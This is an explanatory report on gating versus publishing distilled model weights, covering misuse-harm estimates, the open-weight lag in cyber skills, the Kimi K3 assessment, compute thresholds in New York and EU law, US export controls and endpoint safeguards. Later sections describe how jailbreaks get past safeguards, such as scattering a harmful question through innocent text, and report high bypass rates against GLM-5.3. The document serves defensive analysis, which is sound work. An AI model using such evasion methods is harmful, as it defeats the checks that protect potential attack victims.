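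Under the formula, if gating a model is worthwhile each month, it is worthwhile even for one month unless the one-off downsides are large. The common argument that withholding a model is pointless because open ones will soon catch up is therefore incomplete, although a shorter wait does reduce what gating can achieve. The argument is much stronger when an equal model is already available.

### When the harm estimate is uncertain

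In the example, gating stops being worthwhile if publishing would add less than 5 units of harm a month, so the decision holds even if the estimate of 10 is nearly twice the true figure. Estimates of misuse can easily be further off than that, and the errors are lopsided because a small chance of very serious harm can account for most of the average.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that publishing adds 3 units a month and a 10% chance that it adds 73, because somebody finds a dangerous use that the tests missed. The average is still 10, so gating is still better by 25 units on average. But nine times out of ten, gating will turn out worse than publishing by 10 units, and the tenth time it will turn out better by 340. A developer who looked only at the most likely outcome would publish.

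If the chance of the bad outcome is 2% instead of 10%, average harm falls to 4.4 units a month. Gating then averts 12 units of harm over five months at a loss of 15, so publishing is better. The two options break even at just under 3%. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare misuse precisely enough to be confident that it is above or below that threshold, so a developer who gives only one harm figure hides the most important part of the calculation.

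Another reason for caution is that a developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back after that.

This makes waiting valuable when the developer can learn something in the meantime. With a 2% chance of the bad outcome, publishing now beats keeping the weights closed for all five months by an average of 3 units. Suppose another month of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous. In 98 cases out of 100, the developer would then publish for the remaining four months and gain 8 units, at 2 a month. In the other two, it would keep the weights closed. The average gain from waiting a month is therefore about 7.8 units, compared with 3 from publishing now. If the developer would learn nothing in the extra month, waiting only delays the benefits.

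The harm from a model's weights can also grow after release, as other people fine-tune the model and build better tools around it. A harm estimate made on release day should allow for this.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

L depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the lag for cyber skills was 4 to 7 months. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

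For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. The easiest suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest suited someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released by the American company Anthropic that February. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

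AISI also had the models attack simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyber skills even when new. The upper figure of seven months therefore applies to the best open model, and others may be further behind.

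AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulations. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. On the other hand, AISI did not tune its setup to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

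The estimate is also of little use for predicting how open models would develop next. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had recorded. The open models in AISI's July comparison had only matched closed models from before those jumps. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which describes a test of a newer Chinese open model, reports that the gap has broadly held.

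Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability by combining many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. With the same models and scores, the average rose to six months when the open model had to score higher than the closed one instead of merely being statistically close.

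Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't release all their best models. Its previous estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the general lag seems to have grown slightly, while AISI found the cyber lag shrinking. For cyber skills alone, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring long-run trends by comparing models from every period on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its time. A developer should try a range of lags, say three to ten months, rather than rely on one number.

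All these figures compare the strongest open models with the strongest closed ones. A distilled student is usually weaker than the strongest closed models, so an open equivalent arrives sooner. If open models lag closed ones by five months, a student that matches the best closed models of three months ago should have an open equivalent in about two months. If it only matches the best closed models of eight months ago, an equally capable open model probably already exists.

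But the open model must also be comparable in size. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, describes its latest open model as in the 3-trillion-parameter class, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Few people can run a model that big. A student model that had the same dangerous skill and ran on a laptop would make that skill available to many more people, even if the larger model had been out for months.

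### The test of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a real case where the choice of baseline matters. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. After the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

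The main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site that suggested distillation might explain Kimi K3's weakness here. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, because it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

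On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had a foothold.

Kimi K3's lag behind the best closed models is only partly reassuring, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal who can't get past a closed model's filters, the relevant comparison is with the best open model already available. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. Kimi K3 scored about 8 points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and got six steps further on the network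 test. That is a modest increase, but even a model far behind the frontier can give some attackers more capability than they had before.

Both institutes called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their overall rating of its cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The assessment is still a good example of what a developer can learn in a few days by serving a model before publishing the weights.

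### Why price matters as well as ability

AISI compared the models' running costs using each developer's advertised prices. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Test | Closed model | Cost | Open model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Short task | Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |
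| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| Network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On the short tasks, the open model cost less than half as much in one pair and about one forty-fifth as much in the other. AISI ran the open models through other hosting companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

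A weak model can cost an attacker less per success than a strong one if each attempt is cheap enough. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one success is c/p. Suppose a strong model succeeds nine times out of ten at $12.50 an attempt, and a weak one succeeds once in twenty at $0.28. A success then costs about $14 with the strong model and $5.60 with the weak one. This comparison holds only when the attacker can retry freely and tell which attempt succeeded.

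The cost of an attack also affects who becomes a target. If an attack costs $500 to prepare, nobody will use it on a victim who has $200 to steal, but at $5 the same victim is worth attacking. A provider that keeps the model behind an endpoint has some control over this cost. It can close accounts, forcing attackers to keep opening new ones, and it sets the price of access, whereas someone with the weights pays only for computing.

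In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but had not yet delivered to users. From the fixes, the model worked out the flaws and built attacks that could read files and steal saved login data from anyone who loaded a malicious page. The method worked against six recent Firefox releases. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, which organised criminals could easily afford, though most pranksters could not.

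Distilled models exist largely because they are cheap, so capability tests alone can miss their main effect. A student model with no new capabilities may still add harm by doing something familiar at a fiftieth of the price. The low price also helps everyone else, including people checking their own software for flaws, so it is both a reason to withhold the weights and a reason to release them.

### A trial with novices in biology

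In biology, even a carefully run experiment leaves the estimate of harm uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off, so the conditions were closer to open weights than to a normal endpoint.

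The core sequence required participants to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Four participants with models completed it (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Success rates were higher with models on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8% with models and 55.3% without), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

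The trial could easily have missed a real effect of the models. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with models tended to get further through the procedures. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on the core sequence 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that range corresponds to about 5% to 15% with a model. For a developer, the result is therefore consistent with anything from no added harm to more than twice as many successful novices.

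Other evidence suggests that language models help novices more with computer work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems on a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compares the two studies and draws the same distinction between digital analysis and physical work.

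About 90% of the participants in Zhang's study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If that is typical, keeping a model behind an endpoint may prevent little of the harm that releasing its weights would cause.

The laboratory trial used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case. They tested neither trained biologists nor models with specialist tools. The trial is fair evidence that a distilled model no stronger than the models of mid-2025 would give novices modest help at most, but it can't support publishing the weights of a model distilled from a late-2026 teacher.

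### What users lose when the weights stay closed

Gating a distilled model preserves many of its benefits. People can still use it to write code or summarise documents, and the provider can still charge little for it. The loss from gating, B in the formula, includes only the benefits people can't get from an endpoint.

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send sensitive records to another company. Kapoor and colleagues identify health care and finance as fields where this privacy is particularly important. They add that developers can adapt an open model to large private datasets or improve it in a language that the original developer neglected. A small student model suits these users well because they can afford the hardware to run it.

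Open weights also allow safety research that an endpoint can prevent. AISI says that some of its own work requires them. The China Unicom team that tested the R1 students could also fine-tune them to repair their refusals because DeepSeek had published the weights. Closed providers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. Tracing a model's biases to their source also requires the training data, which few developers publish. Vetted access could meet some of these research needs, but the provider would then decide who gets to study its product.

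Because released weights can't be recalled, a company that builds on them has a model that no provider can change or withdraw. Customers also have more choice of supplier, because several companies can host the same model and compete on price. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. This heavy use is some evidence that customers want these benefits, though a good part of it might move to a cheap closed endpoint if one offered the same quality.

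Less dependence on one provider could also make society more resilient. If thousands of products rely on the same model, one flaw affects all of them. Kapoor and colleagues compare this with Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in widely used computer chips. But they also note that publishers of open weights don't see how people use their models, which makes the models harder to improve, and that open weights do little to reduce concentration among AI chip makers.

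To estimate B for a particular student, a developer could ask prospective users whether an endpoint would meet their needs and, if not, what they would do instead. Their answers are a better guide than general arguments for openness.

### The cases for publishing and for withholding

The best argument for publishing a model with cyber skills is that defenders need it too. Moonshot says open weights help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports one example, in which Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

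Papadatos, quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't, so giving both the same tool helps the gang first. The Firefox experiment supports this argument. Mozilla had already found and fixed the flaws, but the fixes took a while to reach users, so attackers would still have had time to exploit them. Hospitals typically take much longer than browser makers to install updates.

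Anthropic makes the most detailed case for withholding. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Selected defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which had strong capabilities of the same kind. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. This gave defenders a head start of about four months, close to the five in the worked example.

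Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. A supporter of Moonshot's position could add that giving selected partners a head start does little for the small organisations and neglected systems that those partners never examine. The number of vulnerabilities found also doesn't fully measure the harm averted, because a flaw remains dangerous until users install the fix. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Moonshot and Hugging Face benefit from open ones, so each company has a commercial reason to favour its own position.

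The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of cyber capability. This is a marginal-risk rule that uses the best existing models as its baseline. The rule is lenient if the baseline includes closed models, because a model can be well below them and still be the most capable one that people can run without safeguards, as Kimi K3 appeared to be in July 2026. A stricter developer would compare its model with the best open weights of similar size and running cost.

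Even the stricter rule has a weakness when many developers follow it. Each assumes that comparable open weights will arrive anyway, but they arrive because one of these developers publishes. If five companies have similar student models and each expects another to publish next month, all five may conclude that withholding is pointless, although they could have gained several months by waiting together. A developer can't solve this alone, but it should be honest about how sure it is that somebody else will publish. A rival's announced release date is good evidence, considerably stronger than an average lag calculated from other companies' models.

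## Checking the laws on publishing and hosting a distilled model

A developer who has decided to publish a student model or keep it behind an endpoint still has to check that the law allows it. The rules in New York and the European Union depend mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These rules fit distilled models badly, because distillation gives a student abilities with far less compute than its teacher needed. Export controls depend on who receives the model, and contract law depends on where the training data came from.

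A hypothetical student model illustrates the compute rules. It has 8 billion parameters, and its developer trains it from scratch on 10 trillion tokens. Of these, 3 trillion come from a 400-billion-parameter teacher that the developer also owns. The teacher generated 6 trillion tokens, and the developer discarded half for low quality. Training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A common approximation for the compute needed to train a language model is

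$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the student this gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Writing a token takes only about a third as much computing per parameter as training on one, because the model's weights don't change. The teacher's 6 trillion tokens therefore took about 2 × 400 billion × 6 trillion, or 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, ten times as much as training the student.

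### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, a New York law on the largest AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version explicitly covered distilled models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), that version counted a model as a "frontier model" if its developer made it by distilling another frontier model and the compute cost more than $5 million. Other models had to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in compute costs.

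Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the distillation clause and has no cost threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The example student used about one two-hundredth of that amount, or about a twentieth if the teacher's writing is counted too. The Act therefore puts no duties on its developer for publishing or serving it, however dangerous testing shows it to be.

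The old clause might have covered the distilled model, but that could have depended on whether the cost of generating the teacher's text counted. Training the student would cost about $540,000, assuming H100 chips run at half their peak speed and cost $2 an hour each. Including the teacher's text brings the total to about $5.9 million.

A student can still be a frontier model if it starts from the weights of one. Under the amended Act, a developer who modifies an existing model has to count the compute from the original training run as well as the later fine-tuning. If a developer removes most of the layers from a very large model and trains the rest on the original model's outputs, the student may be small, but its compute arguably includes the whole original run. A developer who builds students this way should get legal advice before relying on their small size.

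The Act has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which covers both endpoints and downloads. A developer must publish a short report on a frontier model's intended uses and restrictions before deploying it. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. They face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

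Keeping a teacher private does not exempt it from the Act either. The example teacher is over the threshold, and if its owner has enough revenue, the owner must regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally.

California has a similar law with the same compute threshold, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendments bring New York's law closer to it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls both laws possible "prime targets" under an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

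### How the EU counts a student's compute

The EU's AI Act sets duties for every "general-purpose" model and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ operations, as the example student's does. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes systemic risk. A later update to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU amended the Act in May 2026, but the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, keeps the 10²⁵ figure.

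For the higher threshold, the developer has to count the compute used to train the student. If the student learns from synthetic text that isn't public, the compute used to generate that text also counts, including for text the developer discarded. The developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the teacher.

| Compute | Operations | EU systemic-risk test | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
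| Training the student | 4.8 × 10²³ | Counts | Counts |
| Teacher writing 6 trillion private tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Threshold | | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

The EU total is about 5.3 × 10²⁴, roughly half the threshold. But if the developer had kept only one token in four, the teacher would have had to generate 12 trillion tokens, bringing the total to just over 10²⁵. The developer would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning this. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer this close to the threshold should prepare for both outcomes.

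Under the rule, compute spent on synthetic text doesn't count toward the threshold if the text is publicly accessible. An odd side effect is that the developer could get back under the threshold by publishing the teacher's outputs, which anyone could then use to train another student.

The treatment of distilled models has also confused lawyers. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that the original model's compute counts towards a distilled version's total, but the guidelines' annex excludes the compute used to train "parent" models in distillation.

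A company that distils its own teacher still has some reason for caution. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the European Commission mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and it treats whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. On a broad reading, the example student could be a version of its teacher, whose training compute is well above 10²⁵ FLOP. The annex is more specific and seems the better guide for a student trained from scratch, but the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

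A low compute total doesn't guarantee the lighter rules either. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. For a strong distilled student, this power may matter more than the compute threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the threshold as based on 2023 technology. Experts and EU governments have asked for an update. If the Commission raises the threshold, even fewer students will reach it.

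Many students, including those of DeepSeek-R1, start from existing models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. If another company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10²³ operations, the threshold would be 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning that model on 5 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the threshold. Most developers who distil this way would therefore have no duties under this part of the Act.

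### What the open-source exemption covers

For a developer who does have duties, publishing the weights reduces them slightly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that serving a model through an API and offering it for download both count as placing it on the market. A provider who keeps the weights closed must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
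- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content.

The open-source exemption removes the first three duties but not the last two. To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it for free. A licence that limits use to research or requires large companies to pay does not qualify. The Commission still allows reasonable checks on who downloads the model, and proportionate licence terms against dangerous uses.

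The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk. Whether or not the weights are open, its provider has all five duties and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The example student is below the threshold, so its developer would avoid some paperwork by publishing it. That saving is small compared with the harms and benefits of release, so it shouldn't decide whether to publish.

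The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, though a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

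### The June 2026 export directive

In June 2026, the US government showed how suddenly it can interrupt access to a model on an American company's servers. Anthropic had recently launched Claude Fable 5, which the newsletter *One Fable Was Capped, Thousands Will Bloom* describes as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 with added safeguards for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. On 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive covering both models. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department required a licence to export them to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States.

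In US export law, "foreign person" depends on a person's legal status, not their location, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough to comply. A German engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa, for example, is a foreign person. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. Confluence (2026), a newsletter by a team that had been planning projects with Fable that afternoon, quotes the notice Anthropic posted that evening suspending access immediately.

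Access returned on 1 July, after nearly three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system for advanced models.

The Commerce Department is unlikely to take this much interest in a weak student. It is more likely to do so with a strong one, especially if the teacher is already under a licence requirement, and the developer should ask whether that requirement extends to the student before serving it abroad. A provider that checks users' identities and purposes before granting access could also record their nationality, which might let it keep serving some customers instead of cutting off everyone. This preparation is needed even with good filters, because the directive covered Fable despite its safeguards.

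### Is using a hosted model an export?

The directive relied on treating access to a hosted model as an export, and Khawam asks whether the law supports this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines an export as sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a server in Virginia, they get text back, but the weights stay in Virginia.

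This is the main argument against the directive, and the government's past practice supports it. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Commerce Department treated access to computing over the internet as a service, not an export of the hardware or software behind it. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to the remote use of controlled items. The bill did not become law, but its sponsors would have had little reason to write it if existing law clearly covered remote use.

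The government's defenders can reply that the foreign user's gain is what matters. A person who can direct a model to find and exploit software flaws has most of what an export control on that model is meant to deny them, even without a copy of the weights. They can add that the model's answers cross the border, and that some may contain technology that needs its own export licence, such as a working design for a controlled weapon. But this second argument supports controls on particular answers better than it supports a ban on every use of a model, including harmless uses such as help with a tax return. The critics seem to have the better case on the ordinary meaning of sending an item abroad, but a provider still has to comply first and can argue in court later.

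Export controls have much less effect on published weights. US export regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted exports of the largest closed models' weights, but the rule didn't cover published weights, and the department abandoned it that May. Even if the law changed, the government's best opportunity to control a model would be before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. Khawam argues that after publication, controls can work only at the right "chokepoints". Restricting access to chips, one possible chokepoint, would do little to control a distilled student that runs on a laptop.

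The law therefore gives governments more control over models behind endpoints than over published ones. This strengthens the case for gating as a way to limit misuse, since an official who learns of a new danger can have the model switched off. The drawback is that customers can lose access to a model they rely on, whereas a hospital running published weights on its own computers would have been unaffected on 12 June.

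China may also restrict what its developers can share. In October 2026 it drafted export controls on AI hacking tools. The final rules could cover general-purpose models that are good at hacking, or only tools built for it. If they cover general-purpose models and apply to published weights, companies such as Z.ai and Moonshot could need permission before releasing their strongest models. Developers elsewhere would then wait longer for comparable open weights, which would make gating more worthwhile. The draft is still too uncertain to factor into a decision about gating.

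### Using another company's teacher

The developer in the example owns its teacher, but many developers use someone else's and need permission to train on its outputs. Closed providers commonly refuse permission, at least for competing models. The Alpaca release, for example, barred commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models.

Open-weight teachers are usually safer, but their licences differ. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also allows it, provided the name of any student the developer distributes begins with "Llama". Terms change, so a developer should keep a dated copy of those in force when it collected the data.

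A provider whose customer breaks these terms can close the account and sue for breach of contract. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a developer who downloads outputs that someone else published may not be in breach. Copyright is less likely to help, because US copyright requires a human author. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that US laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably also not enough against large, state-backed copying.

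The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, is meant to fill this gap. Large campaigns to copy American models through fake accounts prompted the bill. As introduced on 15 April 2026, it would have the government identify foreign people and organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would also consider adding them to the Entity List, which restricts exports to those on it, and the president could freeze their property in the United States.

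Under the bill, an attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The person must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from signs such as the number of queries, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development.

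The third option is the controversial one because it would cover a good deal of ordinary distillation. For example, a researcher in Toronto might open an account in her own name, save 2,000 answers and fine-tune a small model on them for a paper. If the provider's terms forbid this, she would have carried out a model extraction attack. She would also become an "entity of concern", a label that covers people linked to China or Russia and any foreign person who carries out such an attack. The definition has no minimum number of queries and doesn't require harm. An American who did the same would face at most the provider's own remedies, since the list and sanctions apply only to foreign persons.

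The bill excludes training that complies with the provider's terms, which it describes as a legitimate research method. Officials would also have little reason to pursue a graduate student. But the exclusion lets private companies decide which research is legitimate, and a company could turn a permitted project into an attack by changing its terms. The Center for Data Innovation supports action against large-scale copying but wants targeted changes so that the bill doesn't discourage legitimate research. One way to do this is to limit the bill to fraud and the evasion of access controls, which would still cover campaigns that rely on fake accounts.

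The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* proposes that the government go further, with amendments on cooperation with industry and separate measures on the link between distillation attacks and access to advanced chips.

The bill is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, a day before the White House issued a memorandum on the same problem, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), from the bill tracker The Lobby, records a committee vote of 43 to 0 for an amended version, with votes in the full House and the Senate still to come. A foreign developer planning to distil an American model should read the amended wording, which may be narrower or broader than the original. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early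 January 2027.

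## Building the filters and access tiers of a closed endpoint

Keeping a model's weights on a server lets the provider check every request, but someone still has to build the checks. Suppose a user pastes in 300 lines of a web server's code and asks the model to find the security flaws. The user may maintain that server or want to break into it, and the request can be identical in both cases.

The table below lists the provider's checks in the order that request goes through them. The user may get the answer, a refusal or an answer from a weaker model.

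| Stage | Information it uses | Main cost | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Identity, payment, past use | Delay at sign-up | Fake or stolen accounts |
| Input filter | The prompt | A model run before the answer | Disguised or scattered requests |
| Prompt rewriting | The prompt | Extra tokens or a model run | Changes what the user meant |
| The model's own refusals | Prompt and answer so far | Almost nothing per request | Jailbreaks |
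| Post-generation classifier | The answer, sometimes with the prompt | A second model running alongside | Answers in coded language |
| Logging and review | Many requests over time | Storage, staff and privacy | Harm comes before the review |

### Checking the account and the prompt

A basic account check confirms that the customer has paid and that the provider hasn't banned the account. It takes almost no computing, but it uses no information about the request, and a banned customer can often come back with a new email address.

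The simplest input filter is a list of forbidden words, but it would block the server's maintainer for writing "exploit" and miss an attacker who avoided the word. Providers therefore fine-tune language models to classify prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this. The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

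A model without safety training then writes examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and answers. Software translates them, paraphrases them and inserts them into known jailbreaks, and a language model generates further attacks. The team trains the classifier on this material and on harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new training data. The permitted half of the list needs as much care as the forbidden half, because otherwise the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

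An input filter must classify a prompt before the model has written anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes attackers who scattered the pieces of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking text and had the model reassemble them. Attacks like this also make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get a much worse assistant, though the gap between the two attack scores suggests that better attacks could preserve more of the model's ability.

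For some high-risk subjects, OpenAI has used an arrangement that needs less compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks only whether the text concerns a topic such as biology, and a second classifier, which needs more compute, examines whatever is on topic. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising bad intent, so the fast classifier can be small.

### Prompt rewriting

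A provider can rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, an image generator released in 2023, used ChatGPT to expand short requests into detailed prompts, and the same step could replace a public figure's name with a general description. A request for a named politician in handcuffs might produce a picture of an anonymous man in a suit. Rewriting suits image generators fairly well because a ten-word request leaves most of the image unspecified, and the system has to fill in the rest.

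With a language model, the provider can add safety instructions around the user's text. For the web server request, the added text might read: "Explain each flaw and how to fix it, but do not write working attack code." The maintainer still gets most of what they need, and the instruction adds only a few dozen tokens. But it works only if the model follows it, and a jailbreak that gets the model to ignore its safety training may get it to ignore this instruction too.

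The provider can also have another model paraphrase the prompt before the main model receives it. Some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of odd characters, which a paraphrase destroys. But a harmful request in ordinary words keeps its meaning when paraphrased, so this does little to stop it. Paraphrasing also delays the start of the answer, because a model has to rewrite the whole prompt first.

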